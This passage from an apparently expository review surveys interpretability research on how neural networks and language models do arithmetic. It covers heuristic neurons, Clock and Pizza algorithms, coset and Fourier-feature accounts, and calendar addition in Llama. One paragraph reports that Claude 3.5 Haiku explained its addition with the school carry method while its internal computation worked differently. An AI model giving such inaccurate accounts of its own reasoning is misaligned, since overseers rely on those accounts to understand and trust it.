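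This evidence is weak because the difference is slight, the sample is small, and the measure leaves out how strongly the same neurons favour wrong answers, although an error occurs only when a wrong answer has a higher total. The simplest version of the bag-of-heuristics view predicts errors where few rules cover a problem, but a count of the rules did not support this.

### How the rules develop in training

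The heuristics might have replaced an earlier method, just as the circles in the modular-addition network gradually replaced memorised answers. To check, Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000, the earliest at which they considered its arithmetic good enough to study, to the final step, 143,000.

More of the finished model's heuristic neurons were in place at each successive stage of training. At the intermediate stages, the neurons that would last until the end accounted on average for 79 per cent of the total contribution of all heuristic neurons, and the others became less important over time. At every stage, switching off 25 neurons per layer that matched the rules for a problem brought accuracy close to zero, while switching off random heuristic neurons reduced it much less. The researchers say this makes a separate algorithmic mechanism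 "unlikely".

The result is a good reason to doubt that an exact method appeared and then disappeared after step 23,000, but it doesn't cover earlier training. Pythia also finished training with only 30 per cent accuracy on addition and 4 per cent on subtraction, so it may be a poor guide to how Llama3-70B learned to get 99 per cent of subtractions right.

Nikankin and colleagues also point out two limits of their method. People chose the rule types by looking for patterns they could recognise, so the list reflects human ideas about numbers. The neurons that matched no rule type may implement heuristics too, or may do something nobody has thought to look for. All four models also represent multi-digit numbers as single tokens, so the researchers accept that the conclusion might differ for models with one token per digit, like the small ones that Quirke and colleagues studied.

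### The heuristics hypothesis

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* (Sodium, 2024) makes a much broader claim about neural networks in general. Sodium writes under a pseudonym on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and presents the post as a deliberately strong version of an idea that may be false.

The post defines a heuristic as a simple, local and interpretable function that a network learns from its training data. One example is a rule that strengthens the signal for "dog" when the network has detected dog ears and a dog snout. Another is a lookup that returns Paris for the location of the Eiffel Tower. Each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. The rules can therefore form chains, which makes the post's picture broader than a bag in the strict sense.

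The title makes two claims. "All there is" means that collections of heuristics are a useful model of what networks compute, and that networks handle new situations by combining heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. Language models may still search or plan, but the post proposes that they do so using heuristics. "All you need" means that learning more heuristics, and more ways to combine them, would be enough to reach or surpass human-level AI. Sodium is less confident of this second claim. The argument for it is that larger models are more capable and that scaling mostly adds heuristics and combinations of them, so nobody can yet say where the limit is.

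The post proposes that researchers look for heuristics instead of cataloguing the concepts a network represents. An explanation of one output would be a set of heuristics that matches the network's real computation, leaves nothing out, includes nothing unnecessary and makes sense to a person, probably with help from AI. Several sets could meet this standard for the same output. Sodium guesses that a single output might involve between a thousand and a million heuristics.

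A passage added to the post after the arithmetic study appeared cites the study as support, because arithmetic is the task where a model seemed most likely to learn an algorithm. According to the passage, a model would probably learn a general algorithm in the limit of training, but AI could transform society long before then.

Sodium acknowledges a bias in the evidence: simple heuristics are easier to find than complex structures, so researchers would find more of them even if they were not typical. The same bias affects the arithmetic results, since Nikankin and colleagues looked for patterns in single neurons. Belinkov (2025), who co-wrote the arithmetic study, also notes in the talk *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability* that current methods focus on simple tasks and small models. Results from such tasks and models are a narrow basis for a claim about all neural networks.

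### Whether the hypothesis predicts anything

Any computation can be described as a bag of heuristics if there is no limit on the number of rules. Sodium calls this the theory's biggest weakness, because it makes the hypothesis compatible with every prediction about how future systems will behave. Even the Clock procedure for modular addition meets the definition in Sodium's post, because its products and weighted sums are simple functions learned in training, and later layers use their outputs.

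Sodium answers that the important claim is only that people will be able to understand networks once they break them down into heuristics. That claim could turn out to be false. Jeremy Gillen, a commenter on the post, replied that it does not follow from the definition, because every logic gate in a computer is easy to understand, but that does not make the whole computer understandable. In *All of Sodium's Comments + Replies*, Sodium expects automated tools to do much of the work and doubts that people would need to understand so many heuristics at once.

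Gillen also suggested making the hypothesis testable by adding numerical limits, for instance that each heuristic depends on fewer than five earlier ones and influences fewer than five later ones, or that a model contains fewer than 50 layers of heuristics. Sodium agreed that such limits would make the claim stronger but wanted more experiments before choosing any, and conceded that the hypothesis makes few concrete predictions so far.

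Another critic, Daniel Tan, argued that researchers can hardly ever tell which heuristic a model is using, since a slightly more general rule will always fit the same observations. Two rules that agree on every tested problem can still make different predictions about the next one. In response, Sodium expressed some hope for bilinear MLPs, a type of layer whose computation researchers can analyse directly from the weights.

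The arithmetic study is less vulnerable to these objections. Its rules come from a fixed list, and its experiments could have failed. For example, removing the rule for 150 to 180 might have hurt all subtractions equally. But the broader hypothesis can accommodate results that seem to count against it. One commenter cited a test of GPT-4 on decoding text where every letter had been shifted the same number of places along the alphabet. The most common shift in online text is 13, so a model with rules only for familiar cases should do best there. GPT-4 did well on 13, but it also did much better than expected on a shift of 1, and it was more accurate on small shifts than on large ones. The commenter thought this suggested a general method. Sodium replied that a rule for moving a letter forward one place would produce the same results if the model could repeat it only a limited number of times.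 Sodium also allowed that such a set of rules might count as an algorithm.

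## A third view: clean algorithms that people do not recognise

If a set of rules can count as an algorithm, we need a way to tell when it does. Computer hardware offers useful examples, because engineers routinely turn exact procedures into large collections of small rules that all operate at once.

### An adder made of local checks

The addition method taught in school takes one step per column, because each column needs the carry from the one before. A network with a fixed number of layers has only a fixed number of steps. A fast circuit for adding binary numbers, which use only the digits 0 and 1, works out all the carries at the same time.

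The circuit relies on two facts about each position. A position generates a carry if both its digits are 1, and it passes on an incoming carry if at least one of its digits is 1. A carry therefore reaches a position exactly when some lower position generates one and every position in between passes it on. Here is 0111 + 0001, or 7 + 1:

| Position from the right | Digits | Generates a carry | Passes a carry on | Carry arriving | Digit of the answer |
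|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | yes | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | no | yes | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 and 0 | no | yes | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 and 0 | no | no | 1 | 1 |

The answer is 1000, which is binary for 8. To find whether a carry reaches position 4, the circuit makes three checks: whether position 3 generates a carry, whether position 2 generates one that position 3 passes on, and whether position 1 generates one that positions 2 and 3 pass on. Only the last check succeeds here, but one success is enough to produce the carry. A four-digit adder needs ten such checks and a 64-digit adder needs 2,080. The circuit makes all the checks at once, so the number of steps stays the same however long the numbers are.

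Someone who examined this circuit without knowing its purpose would find something like the rules in Llama3-8B. The last check amounts to "if both numbers end in 1, at least one has a 1 in the second place, and at least one has a 1 in the third, add 1 to the fourth digit". It applies to 36 of the 256 possible sums. Removing it would make 16 of those wrong. The other 20 would still be correct because another check also produces the carry, and the remaining 220 would not change.

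Accuracy would therefore be 56 per cent on problems that fit the removed rule and 100 per cent on all others. The adder is exact, yet the damage would be as uneven as when Nikankin and colleagues removed addition rules from Llama3-8B.

### When a list of rules is one algorithm

Circuit complexity, the branch of computer science that studies such circuits, has a test for this. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so an adder for four-digit numbers can't add five-digit ones. Solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length, and nothing so far requires the circuits in a family to be similar.

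If the circuit for each input length can be chosen freely, a family of circuits can solve problems that no program can. For example, no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A family of circuits can, because all programs can be numbered and the circuit for length n can output a fixed yes or no, whichever is right for program n. No program could write out these circuits. Theorists exclude such families by requiring uniformity, which means that a single program must be able to produce the circuit for any length. On this definition, an algorithm is one finite description that generates a circuit for every length.

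The adder passes the test because every check at every length follows from the sentence about generating and passing on carries. A lookup table also passes, since a short program can print one, but a table of all sums of two 64-digit binary numbers would have 2¹²⁸ entries, while the adder has 2,080 checks. A sensible test should therefore require both a short description and a circuit that stays small as the numbers get longer.

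The strict test is uninformative for a trained network, because the network has one size and some program can always produce a single finite list by containing it. Two weaker tests remain. The first is whether the description is much shorter than the list of rules, which is close to Seiller's requirement of compression. The sentence about carries is hardly shorter than a list of ten checks, but it is much shorter than a list of 2,080. The second test uses networks trained on problems of different sizes in place of the missing family, and checks whether one description predicts what all of them learn.

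### The Pizza algorithm

A short description can still be hard to spot. The Clock procedure for modular addition adds two angles by multiplying coordinates. Zhong and colleagues found networks that start from the same circles but average the two points, which gives the midpoint of the line between them:

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2)

½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · sin(w(a+b)/2)

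The midpoint lies in the direction w(a+b)/2, half the angle that the Clock computes. Its distance from the centre depends on the difference between a and b. On an ordinary clock, 9 and 8 add up to 5. They sit at 270° and 240°, so their midpoint lies at 255°, 0.97 of the way to the edge. The numbers 1 and 4 also add up to 5, and their midpoint lies at 75°, 0.71 of the way out. These directions are opposite, so both midpoints lie on one line through the centre, as do the midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 5. Each answer has its own line, and the lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name.

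The network then has to double the direction. Twice 255° is 510°, which is 150° after a full turn, and twice 75° is also 150°, the position of 5 on the clock. Doubling does not require multiplication. Zhong and colleagues point out that |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and a pair of neurons can produce an absolute value. The two procedures give a candidate answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

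Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is a weakness when the two inputs are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the disc, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8. Every candidate therefore scores 0 in both cases, although the right answers are 8 and 10. A prime modulus has no exact opposites, but near-opposites still score close to 0. In a Pizza network for modulus 59, accuracy was 33 per cent when the researchers kept only one circle, 91 per cent with three and 100 per cent with all six. The three extra circles helped because they place numbers that were nearly opposite close together. A Clock network needed only three circles to reach 100 per cent.

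When Zhong and colleagues varied how much attention could depend on the input, from not at all to fully, the networks switched sharply from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm. They argue that attention supplies the multiplication the Clock needs, while ordinary neurons easily supply the absolute values the Pizza needs. A researcher who checked a Pizza network only for products of coordinates would have missed its algorithm.

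### Neurons as strips under a curve

Zhong and colleagues established the doubling step by running every possible input through the MLP, which shows what the layer computes but not how. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out the mechanism in a Pizza network with 512 neurons.

Most of the neurons worked mainly at one frequency. Apart from the factor that depends on a − b, such a neuron's activation is ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)], where φ is an angle specific to the neuron and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The neuron then changes the score of each answer c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ), so its output angle is twice its input angle. Adding up many such neurons approximates an integral:

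∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a+b−c)), with φ running from −π to π

An integral is the area under a curve, and it can be estimated by cutting that area into narrow strips and adding up their areas. Each neuron contributes one strip. Its angle φ sets the strip's position, its weights set the width, and its activation and effect on the answer set the height. The angles cover the circle roughly evenly, and the total came within 3 to 5 per cent of the true area.

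Such a neuron looks like a crude rule on its own, because it fires on about half of the possible inputs and raises the scores of about half the answers. But one short instruction generates all the neurons of a given frequency: spread the angles φ evenly around the circle and write the output at 2φ. This instruction is the same length for 50 neurons as for 500, so the collection of crude rules passes the compression test.

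Yip and colleagues trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output. Among those 100, the integral held to within 10 per cent in 295 of 358 cases, one for each frequency in each network. They also used the integral to bound the layer's error from the weights alone, without running the network on every input. The bounds were 48 to 70 per cent, far above the real error, and they attributed the gap to an incomplete understanding of how the strips overlap.

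Their analysis also explained a component that looked like noise. The network's scores fitted the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with 98 per cent of the variance explained against 86, because most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency. This response adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)). When a and b are opposite, −cos(w(a−b)) equals 1, so the term raises the right answer's score where the Pizza score is zero.

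Later work challenges the distinction between the two procedures. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to the neurons in hundreds of networks, grouping the neurons by frequency. These inputs formed the same filled disc whether attention was fixed or learned, which is the shape that averaging would produce. The same was true of a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

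That casts doubt on the intermediate steps in Nanda's network, which Nanda and colleagues had traced to products formed by attention heads, but it does not overturn the cosine formula that reproduces the network's output. So even for the field's best-understood example, researchers agree more about what the network computes than about how it does so.

### A dispute over permutations

Researchers also disagreed about a harder task, combining permutations. A permutation reorders a set of items, and performing two in a row gives a third permutation. Five items have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 ordered pairs to combine.

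Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on this task and proposed a generalisation of the Clock. It uses representation theory, a branch of mathematics, to represent each permutation a by a matrix ρ(a), so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. The proposed network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), which is largest for the right answer. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the Clock's score. For the permutation network, traces from just two families of matrices explained 85 per cent of the variance in the scores, and using only those traces as the output cut the loss by 70 per cent.

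Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and found a different algorithm. A coset here is a set of permutations with something in common, such as the 24 that put item 5 in position 1. A neuron for this coset adds a number that depends on the first permutation to a number that depends on the second. The total is zero whenever the combined permutation puts item 5 in position 1, so if the neuron fires, item 5 must be somewhere else. There are 25 pairings of an item with a position, and together they identify the permutation, so the network can find the answer by elimination.

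On this account, each neuron follows a narrow rule that is always right when it fires, and the whole set has a short description. Stander and colleagues removed all neurons that did not follow cosets, and accuracy did not change in 126 of 128 networks. They also replaced each neuron's ReLU with an absolute value, so that negative totals count too. This should help if all that matters is whether the total is zero, and the loss dropped from about two millionths to less than a trillionth. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this drop. Stander and colleagues also showed that the traces had fitted so well because the number of cosets that the right answer shares with a candidate correlates with the trace.

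Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, judged that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but that neither had explained how the neurons work together. They proposed a fuller explanation and tested whether a program could use it to guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network faster than by trying every input. Across 100 networks, the coset explanation never gave a guarantee above 0 per cent. The new explanation gave a guarantee of at least 95 per cent for 45 networks, but none for about half.

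Wu and colleagues caution that a guarantee of zero is only weak evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal account into a program requires choices that can worsen the guarantee. But they also ran the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that could not have been using cosets and got similar results, so those interventions support cosets less strongly than they seemed to.

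This task gives researchers the same advantages as modular addition, yet they still took 20 months from the first paper to find an account that covers about half the networks. If researchers search a language model for less time and with none of those advantages, their failure to recognise an algorithm is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

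McCracken and colleagues see a single procedure behind the competing accounts of modular addition, and it rests on an old result, the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, there are 13 candidates: 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be one of 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88. Only 10 is on both lists. The theorem guarantees exactly one such number for any pair of remainders, because 7 × 13 = 91 and 7 and 13 have no common factor. A machine can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then finding the one number that has both remainders.

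This doesn't work for a prime modulus such as 113, which has no smaller factors. Networks learn prime moduli anyway, because a circle can also group numbers approximately. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, each step of 6 moves 11 × 6 = 66 sixty-sixths of the way around the circle, a full turn, so all numbers with the same remainder after division by 6 land on the same point. With modulus 67 and the same frequency, a step of 6 falls one sixty-seventh short of a full turn, so 0, 6 and 12 land close together. McCracken and colleagues call such a cluster an approximate coset.

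A neuron that responds to one part of a circle therefore raises the scores of a set of answers that have roughly the same remainder. Neurons at other frequencies raise the scores of other sets, and only the right answer scores highly at every frequency. This explanation applies to both the Pizza and Clock algorithms because it does not depend on whether the network averages or multiplies.

To derive the logarithmic growth in the number of frequencies, McCracken and colleagues consider a score that is a sum of m cosines with randomly chosen frequencies. They prove that for modulus n, with probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every other by more than δm, provided that

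m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For an even chance (ρ = 0.5) and δ = 0.1, modulus 113 needs four frequencies, and a modulus a hundred times larger needs eight. Trained networks can do better than random choice. Nanda's network used five frequencies to reach a margin for which the formula gives eleven.

The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, across a wide range of prime and composite moduli. This is a version of the test with many sizes, since one description predicts what networks of different sizes learn. The exception was networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding, which used every available frequency (29 for modulus 59). Adding a layer or an embedding cut this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

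McCracken and colleagues at first expected to find exact remainders wherever the modulus has factors. Networks for modulus 66 favoured frequencies that give exact cosets, but they often learned only one of these alongside several inexact ones, and the two kinds of neuron behaved much the same. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that the pattern extends to all tasks in this mathematical family, including permutations, where the cosets are exact, but they tested only modular addition themselves.

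The account's weakness is its breadth, since "add up several partial clues until one answer stands out" also describes the three invented rules that picked out 158 as the answer to 226 − 68. The theorem is more specific, because it gives the form of the clues and the number a network needs. A neuron that detects remainders, like some in Llama3-8B, could be part of such a scheme or a rule on its own.

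### Concepts from AlphaZero

Mathematicians knew about cosets and remainders long before anyone trained a network. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, raises the question of whether a network can learn useful ideas that even experts lack. Much of what it learns is already known to chess players. Chughtai and colleagues cite a study in which it learned many human chess concepts between training steps 10,000 and 30,000, and rediscovered human opening theory between steps 25,000 and 60,000.

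Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. They treat whether people can understand a pattern as dependent on their training, so a pattern with no name today may have one after a few lessons. But a teachable concept is much less than a procedure for choosing moves, and thousands of such concepts, each useful in some positions, would fit the bag-of-heuristics view equally well.

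### What the view leaves open

A short description that generates a network's rules would show that the network has a clean algorithm. Failing to find one would not settle the question, because the description may exist but be unfamiliar, and no general procedure can find the shortest description of an arbitrary list. A defender of the third view can therefore always appeal to an algorithm that nobody has recognised yet. Sodium's heuristics hypothesis can always be defended too, because any computation can count as a bag of heuristics.

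Even for modular addition, some networks remain unexplained. By a strict measure, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained placed the numbers on circles. The share was between 6 and 12 per cent for transformers with two, three and four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for future study. Some of these networks may use compact procedures that nobody has described.

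It may be possible to compare networks without first naming their algorithms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) alter the parts of a model that play no role in a task, to make variants that use the same method. They then check whether a second model's internal activity resembles the first model's as closely as the variants' activity does. To test this, they wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 networks for each. Four of the procedures sort the list and two count its entries. Average similarity was 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

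With this method, a researcher could show that an unfamiliar network works like one that people already understand, but not that the computation they share is short, because two networks with the same long list of rules would also match. Sun and Toneva also cite a finding that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits, so even a complete circuit may not show which algorithm a network uses.

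Researchers recognised cosets because they already knew group theory, but no comparable theory exists for most of what a language model does. Arithmetic does have an exact rule, so the third view can make a definite claim about it. To support that claim, its defenders would need a short description that predicts which ranges and remainders the neurons of Llama3-8B detect and how strongly each neuron fires.

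## Do the arithmetic rules of language models form one algorithm?

The best candidate for a single algorithm starts from the way language models store numbers. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, extra training on sums of numbers up to 260, after which it got 99.7 per cent of new sums right. Some of its layers raised the scores of all numbers close to the right answer, and others raised the scores of all numbers with the right remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. For 15 + 93, one MLP favoured even numbers, and five waves with different periods were enough to give 108 the highest score. The same network trained only on sums learned the rough size of the answer but not the remainders, and was less accurate. It reached perfect accuracy when the researchers gave it the number vectors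 from the model pre-trained on general text, so the periodic part seems to come from that text.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for similar structure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, none of which had the extra training. The Llama model is a slightly newer version of the one in the bag-of-heuristics study. They used numbers from 0 to 99 and added short instructions to the prompts. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of these sums right, compared with 23 per cent in the earlier study, which used numbers up to 300.

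They propose that a model represents a number a with nine quantities:

a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The vector for a is the sum of nine fixed vectors, each scaled by one of these quantities. Each cosine and sine pair is a Fourier feature, a point on a circle of period T. On the circle of period 10, for example, 8, 18 and 28 share a point. The term proportional to a stretches each circle into a helix.

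To test this, the researchers ran GPT-J on one sum and replaced its activity for the first number with activity for a different number. Copying in the real activity raised the logit of the new answer by 8.34 at the best layer. The helix formula's prediction raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. The formula had no such effect when they fitted it to the numbers in a shuffled order, so it isn't flexible enough to fit just any data.

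GPT-J then adds in three stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. The researchers put the boundary at layer 19 because MLPs before it act mainly through later parts of the network, while those from layer 19 on act more directly on the scores.

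GPT-J solved 80 per cent of the problems when the researchers fixed all but 4,587 of its neurons, about 1 per cent, at their averages. The input to each of the 4,587 neurons roughly follows one formula, a straight-line term plus waves of the four periods in a, b and a + b. Replacing the real inputs with values from the fitted formulas kept about 75 per cent of the performance.

This formula connects the types of rule that Nikankin and colleagues listed separately. A neuron that follows a wave of period 10 in a + b fires on sums with certain last digits, and one that follows a wave of period 100 fires on a range of sums, so the rules differ only in their constants. But each neuron needs 27 fitted constants, about 124,000 for the whole set, and nothing in the account predicts their values. The formula for the small modular-addition network needed five constants.

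Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the Clock, the method that adds angles by multiplying coordinates. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because they could not isolate the step in which the MLPs combine the two helices. The Pizza, which also starts from circles and ends with the right angle, differs from the Clock in exactly that step. They acknowledge that the Clock may be one method among several. In Llama-3.1-8B, the helix for a + b accounted for less of the effect than in the other two models, which they attribute to the different design of its MLPs.

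### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A similar division of labour appears in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. To trace how it computes 36 + 59, researchers extracted features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to a recognisable property of the text, and mapped which features activate which. One pathway combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and produces an estimate near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to activate a feature for sums that end in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two pathways together give the correct answer.

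This method never carries a digit, because the rough pathway handles the tens. It has a short description and is exact whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. One example can't show whether Claude's estimates are always that close, which depends on how well its rough-size features cover the possible sums.

The last-digit step applies well beyond this sum. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" also fires in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes starts at minute 6, and in references to journal articles. For volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, the model adds 36 to 1959 to predict the year, 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998. So the model uses one small addition table for many kinds of text, though it still looks up the last digit instead of working it out.

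When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. But its internal features on that longer prompt were the same as before and showed no sign of this procedure. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to do addition in a separate way, so its explanation is not evidence about which kind of method it uses.

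### Twenty-eight neurons for sums, months, weekdays and hours

Calendar questions can test whether a language model adds by a general method or by rules tied to number problems. Language models represent the months as points on a circle, so a model could find the month six months after August by moving halfway round, as the small networks did in modular addition. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B instead treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and converts 14 into February.

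To locate the addition, they searched the residual stream for a few directions that carry a single quantity, such as the starting month. Copying only those directions from another run should change the answer as predicted. Just before the MLP of layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months separately. Just after it, their success rate at swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and they could swap the result as a whole.

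Copying the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem tended to make the model answer 14. Across the months questions, the model answered with the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 per cent of the time, and never with a month. Its answers also distinguished sums of 9 from sums of 21, although both stand for September. Copying results from addition problems into months questions turned sums into months about as accurately as the model normally answers months questions.

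To find the neurons responsible, the researchers looked in layer 18 for those whose fixed vectors point mostly along the directions that carry the answer. They chose a cut-off by eye, which left 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the layer. They then tested these neurons in both directions. The table gives the accuracy in per cent. The calendar questions here add at most one full cycle.

| Task | Normal | Only the 28 neurons active in layer 18 | The 28 neurons set to zero |
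|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of numbers from 1 to 100 | 95 | 86 | 24 |
| Months | 81 | 78 | 37 |
| Weekdays | 92 | 90 | 41 |
| Hours | 93 | 81 | 51 |

The other 31 layers are intact in the middle column, so the 28 neurons do most of layer 18's part of the calculation, not the whole calculation. The model also has other ways to reach an answer, since it still solves half the hours questions without these neurons.

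### Working out 18 + 4 from remainders

The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Neurons in a group fire in a pattern that repeats with its period, and their fixed vectors point into the plane of the matching circle. Scaled by their activations, these vectors add up to an arrow whose angle gives the remainder of the sum. For "four hours after 18:00", the remainders are:

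| Period | Remainder of 18 | Remainder of 4 | Remainder of the sum | Numbers from 0 to 99 that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all 50 even numbers |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2, 7, 12 and 17 more |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2, 12, 22 and 7 more |
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 2, 22, 42, 62, 82 |
| 50 | 18 | 4 | 22 | 22, 72 |
| 100 | 18 | 4 | 22 | 22 |

The last row would be enough in exact arithmetic, but as with modulus 113, one large circle separates neighbouring numbers poorly. Neighbours sit only 3.6° apart on the circle of period 100, but on opposite sides of the circle of period 2. If the six circles score candidates as the Clock does and count equally, 22 scores 6, its neighbours 21 and 23 score about 3.1, and the best wrong answers below 100 (2, 42, 62 and 82) score 3.5. Without the circle of period 2, 22 would lead its neighbours by 0.9 instead of 2.9.

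Feucht and colleagues saw this effect in the model when they set only the two neurons in its period-2 group to zero. One of these neurons tracks odd sums and the other even sums. Without them, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

All six periods divide 100, so 22 and 122 have the same positions on the circles and both score 6. That would explain why a copied sum of 14 sometimes came out as 114. Ordinary sums of numbers up to 100 can reach 200, so the model must determine the hundreds digit some other way. Accordingly, with only the 28 neurons active in layer 18, most errors came from sums of two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their cut-off excluded neurons with longer periods.

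### Which claims conflict

For addition, much of the disagreement between the heuristics and Fourier-feature accounts comes from describing the same kind of neuron at two scales. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two readings of the residual stream. In one period-5 neuron, on hours questions, one reading responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The neuron therefore fires strongly for "six hours after 15:00". By itself, it is a narrow rule covering one of the 25 combinations of remainders, much like an entry in Claude's table of last digits, but it also contributes one vector to a sum over its group of neurons, and the direction of that sum gives the right remainder for all 25 combinations.

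Nikankin and colleagues classified neurons one at a time, so they could describe such a neuron correctly and still miss the larger pattern that organises it. But their broader claim, that the model has no algorithm, conflicts with the later results. A bag of heuristics adds up votes for an answer, whereas for "six months after August" the model must first compute 14, which a later step converts to February. The same neurons compute the sum whether the question is about months, hours or plain addition. Llama-3.1-8B therefore has a general adding step that follows a short rule. It finds the remainder of the sum for several periods that divide 100, then keeps the number that fits them all. This resembles the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, with the periods set by the decimal system.

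The two accounts may also complement each other for larger numbers. For 226 − 68, the six remainders would leave 58, 158 and 258 as possible answers. The neuron that Nikankin and colleagues found in layer 24, which favours answers from 150 to 180, would then select 158. It sits well after layer 18, as expected of a neuron that reads out a finished result. This is a conjecture, since Feucht and colleagues did not study subtraction and the two studies used different versions of Llama.

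Studies also disagree about which components do the arithmetic. In GPT-2-XL with extra training on sums, Zhou and colleagues traced the remainders mainly to attention and the rough size mainly to MLPs. In GPT-J and Llama-3.1-8B, MLPs produce both. Both findings can be right, since the models differ, but together they show that language models don't all divide the work between attention and MLPs in the same way.

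*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* compared equations, word problems and Python code to test how general the rules are. It studied many more neurons than the 28, chosen by activation patching from the later layers of Llama-3-8B. Keeping only the neurons shared by all three formats preserved nearly all of the arithmetic signal. Removing them quickly destroyed it, while removing the same number of random neurons did little. Because these tests left attention and the earlier layers intact, they show only that the formats share a last stage of computation, and the earlier steps may differ.

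The researchers also classified the shared neurons by the rule types of Nikankin and colleagues, separately in each format. On average, only 31 per cent of the neurons received exactly the same types in all three formats, although the partial overlap was well above chance. If each neuron implemented one fixed rule, its label should not depend on whether the problem is an equation or a story. The labels' instability favours an account based on the group of neurons over one based on single neurons.

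### Where the account runs out

Researchers still only partly understand how the model combines the two numbers in plain addition. On hours questions, 17 of the 28 neurons read mainly the starting hour through one channel and mainly the number to add through the other. Multiplying the two readings is the kind of operation the Clock needs and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find. But on plain sums, all 28 neurons mix both numbers in both readings. Feucht and colleagues could swap one of the two numbers before layer 18 only about 60 per cent of the time, which suggests that the model has already started to combine them.

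The circles also have less control over the answer than those in the small modular-addition networks, where a formula could replace the network's output. To steer Llama to a chosen sum, Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the Fourier features to ten times their normal size. Even then, the method worked on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January".

Nobody has explained how the model turns 14 into February, and most of the calendar errors occur at this step. Llama-3.1-8B was always right on months questions when the sum was 12 or less, but its accuracy fell to 68 per cent for sums from 12 to 24 and to 31 per cent beyond that. Exact division by 12 would not explain this decline, and the model is also poor at explicit problems with remainders after division by 12. It often has the right sum even when its answer is wrong. On months questions it got wrong,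 such as "twenty months after October", copying the internal result into an addition problem gave the correct sum, 30 in this case, 63 per cent of the time.

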